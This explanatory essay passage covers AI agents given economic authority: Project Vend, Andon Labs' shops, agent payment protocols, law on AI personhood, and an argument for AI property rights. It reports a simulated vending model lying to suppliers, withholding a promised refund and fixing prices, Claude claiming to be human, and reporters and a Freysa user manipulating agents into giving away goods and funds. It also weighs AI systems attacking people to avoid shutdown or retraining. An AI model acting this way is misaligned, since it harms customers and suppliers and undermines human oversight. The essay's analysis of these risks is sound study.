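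Both sides of the argument about competition can use this history. Competition over speed led firms to remove people from individual trades, and regulators didn't put them back. But people still controlled how much a program could do before it was stopped. This was easier than it would be elsewhere, because an exchange can measure prices continuously and cancel trades afterwards. After the flash crash, exchanges and regulators cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the fall. A company that has let an AI system drop half its suppliers can't undo that as easily.

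The programs didn't need much intellect either. The one that sold the futures controlled $4.1 billion and followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

### Shops run by AI

Running a business requires a wider range of decisions than trading does. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the research company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set prices, emailed wholesalers, talked to customers, and asked people from Andon Labs to do the physical work.

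Claude found suppliers for unusual requests but ran its shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the offer in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. For a while it claimed to be a person and said it would put on a blue blazer and deliver goods itself.

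Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025. With newer models, better tools and an AI "chief executive", the shop now had almost no weeks in which it lost money. Anthropic thought that better procedures, such as checking prices before making an offer, had helped more than the chief executive. The chief executive approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

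The Wall Street Journal tried the system in its newsroom that winter. Reporters persuaded the AI shopkeeper to give away goods, including a games console, then showed it forged board documents to get its AI chief executive suspended.

| Business | Money at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, first phase | About $1,000 | Lost roughly a fifth |
| Wall Street Journal machine | $1,000 | Lost hundreds of dollars |
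| Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, 2026 | Over $21,000 | Had under $5,000 left a few weeks after opening |
| Andon Labs' simulated vending machine, run by Claude Opus 4.6 | $500 | Had about $8,000 after a simulated year |

Much of the Stockholm café's spending went on setting up, and it had taken more than $5,700 in sales, the Associated Press reported. But its AI manager, a Google model, ordered 6,000 napkins and some tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In 2026, Andon Labs also gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget and a shop in San Francisco. Luna interviewed and chose the staff, though Andon Labs was their legal employer.

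The simulated machine shows what better models can do when nobody is trying to trick them, but it also shows that they may misbehave to raise profits. Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The model promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it, lied to suppliers, and agreed prices with competing machines. Higher profit alone therefore doesn't justify giving an agent more authority, because some of that profit may come from conduct for which the owner would be liable.

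Claude had real authority over prices and stock in these shops but used it badly. It lacked intellect more than authority. Better models and procedures improved the results, as the loan office formula would predict when a business already follows the system's choices. The experiments are too small to show whether AI could run a large company, and most of the customers were unusually eager to make the system fail.

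### Limits on spending

The newspaper let its AI shopkeeper buy items costing up to $80 without approval and still lost hundreds of dollars. An agent that may spend up to $80 per purchase can lose $800 a day by making ten purchases, so its owner also needs to limit its total spending.

Some payment systems for AI agents limit what the agents can spend. In September 2025 OpenAI and the payments firm Stripe introduced a way to buy through ChatGPT. The seller receives a digital token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same month, uses digitally signed "mandates", such as one that lets an agent buy concert tickets when they go on sale if they cost less than $200. If the agent makes a mistake, the signed record shows what the customer allowed.

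These are limits like the one the minister set for her flood adviser. They cap how much an agent can lose, but the agent can still spend the permitted amount badly. The money also stays in the customer's name.

In November 2024, the developers of an AI agent called Freysa gave it control of a cryptocurrency fund and told it never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send it a message trying to get the money released. After 481 failed attempts, someone got it to treat the function for sending money as the one for receiving it, and it transferred about $47,000. The agent had real authority over the fund, but this only gave people a financial reason to manipulate it.

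### What the law allows

An AI system can't own property in its own name, because the law treats it as property. It can't be a party to a contract either, but it can make one for somebody else. American states have widely adopted a 1999 model law under which two computer programs can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no person knew about or reviewed what the programs did.

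Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a man that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his flight. When he complained to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument, which would have left him with a claim against a program with no money, and ordered the airline to pay.

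The US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. An Ohio bill introduced in September 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property or serving as company directors.

Such laws may not stop a company from doing whatever an AI system decides. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 and 2015 that American law already allows something close to a company run by software. A person sets up a limited liability company with herself as the only member, writes an operating agreement that requires it to follow an algorithm's decisions, gives it some money, and resigns. The company can still own property and make contracts, but it has no members left to overrule the algorithm.

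In many states, a company that has had no members for 90 days must close. Bayern suggests ways around this, such as two companies that own each other. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, agreed that such companies were possible and warned that criminals would find them useful. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts wouldn't read the statutes in a way legislators plainly never intended. Courts could also hold the founder responsible. Wyoming's 2021 law on companies run through blockchain software allowed "algorithmically managed" ones, but only if people could update the software.

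The founder doesn't need to resign, however. She can remain the only member and approve whatever the algorithm proposes, so nobody can object that the company has no human owner. The algorithm would make nearly all the decisions without any formal authority, and the Ohio bill's ban on AI directors wouldn't apply. She could take back control at any time, which is a real protection as long as she pays attention and is willing to step in even when the arrangement is making her a lot of money.

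### Should AI systems own things?

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law should let some AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Their *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) defends this mainly as a way to protect people. The argument applies to future systems that can plan, have aims different from ours and are strong enough to do serious harm.

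Under present law, people may switch such a system off or retrain it whenever they like. If the system is pursuing aims, this gives it a reason to act against people first. People can foresee this, so they have a reason to switch it off before it acts. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, as in the game between the two firms.

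Salib and Goldstein propose trade as the solution. If AI systems can earn and keep money, and people can buy their work, both sides gain from every year of peace. If this raises the value of peace from 3 to 6, while attacking a peaceful partner still yields 5, neither side wants to attack. A general promise of peace would be less convincing, because neither side could be sure the other would keep it. Contracts start small, courts can enforce them, and each one that both sides honour makes the next more credible.

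Even with trade, a side in this example that expects an attack does better by attacking, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0, so each side must trust the other to stay peaceful. An AI system would have to believe that a government that granted it property wouldn't take it back after an election. Governments keep such promises to foreign companies much of the time, partly because other investors are watching.

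A more serious problem is that the value of attacking may rise as AI systems become more capable. If it rose from 5 to 8 while peace still yielded 6, the arrangement would fail when people needed it most. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. Even an AI system that does everything better than people has limited computing power, so it may gain by paying people for some tasks and saving its computing power for others. Trade can therefore be worth something to a very capable system, but it may still be worth less than taking people's land and power stations, so the argument also depends on people being able to defend themselves.

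If AI systems can own property, people could also lose economic influence without any attack. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while everybody else's grows by 3%. After about 30 years, they would legally own half of all wealth. Kulveit and colleagues recommend restrictions on AI ownership for reasons like this.

An AI system that owned property could also pay for damage it caused, and it would have something to lose if it broke a contract. The chatbot in the Air Canada case had no money of its own, but people already get most of this benefit by making the company that runs the system pay. It would also be hard to decide who owed the money if a system in debt made a thousand copies of itself and deleted the original.
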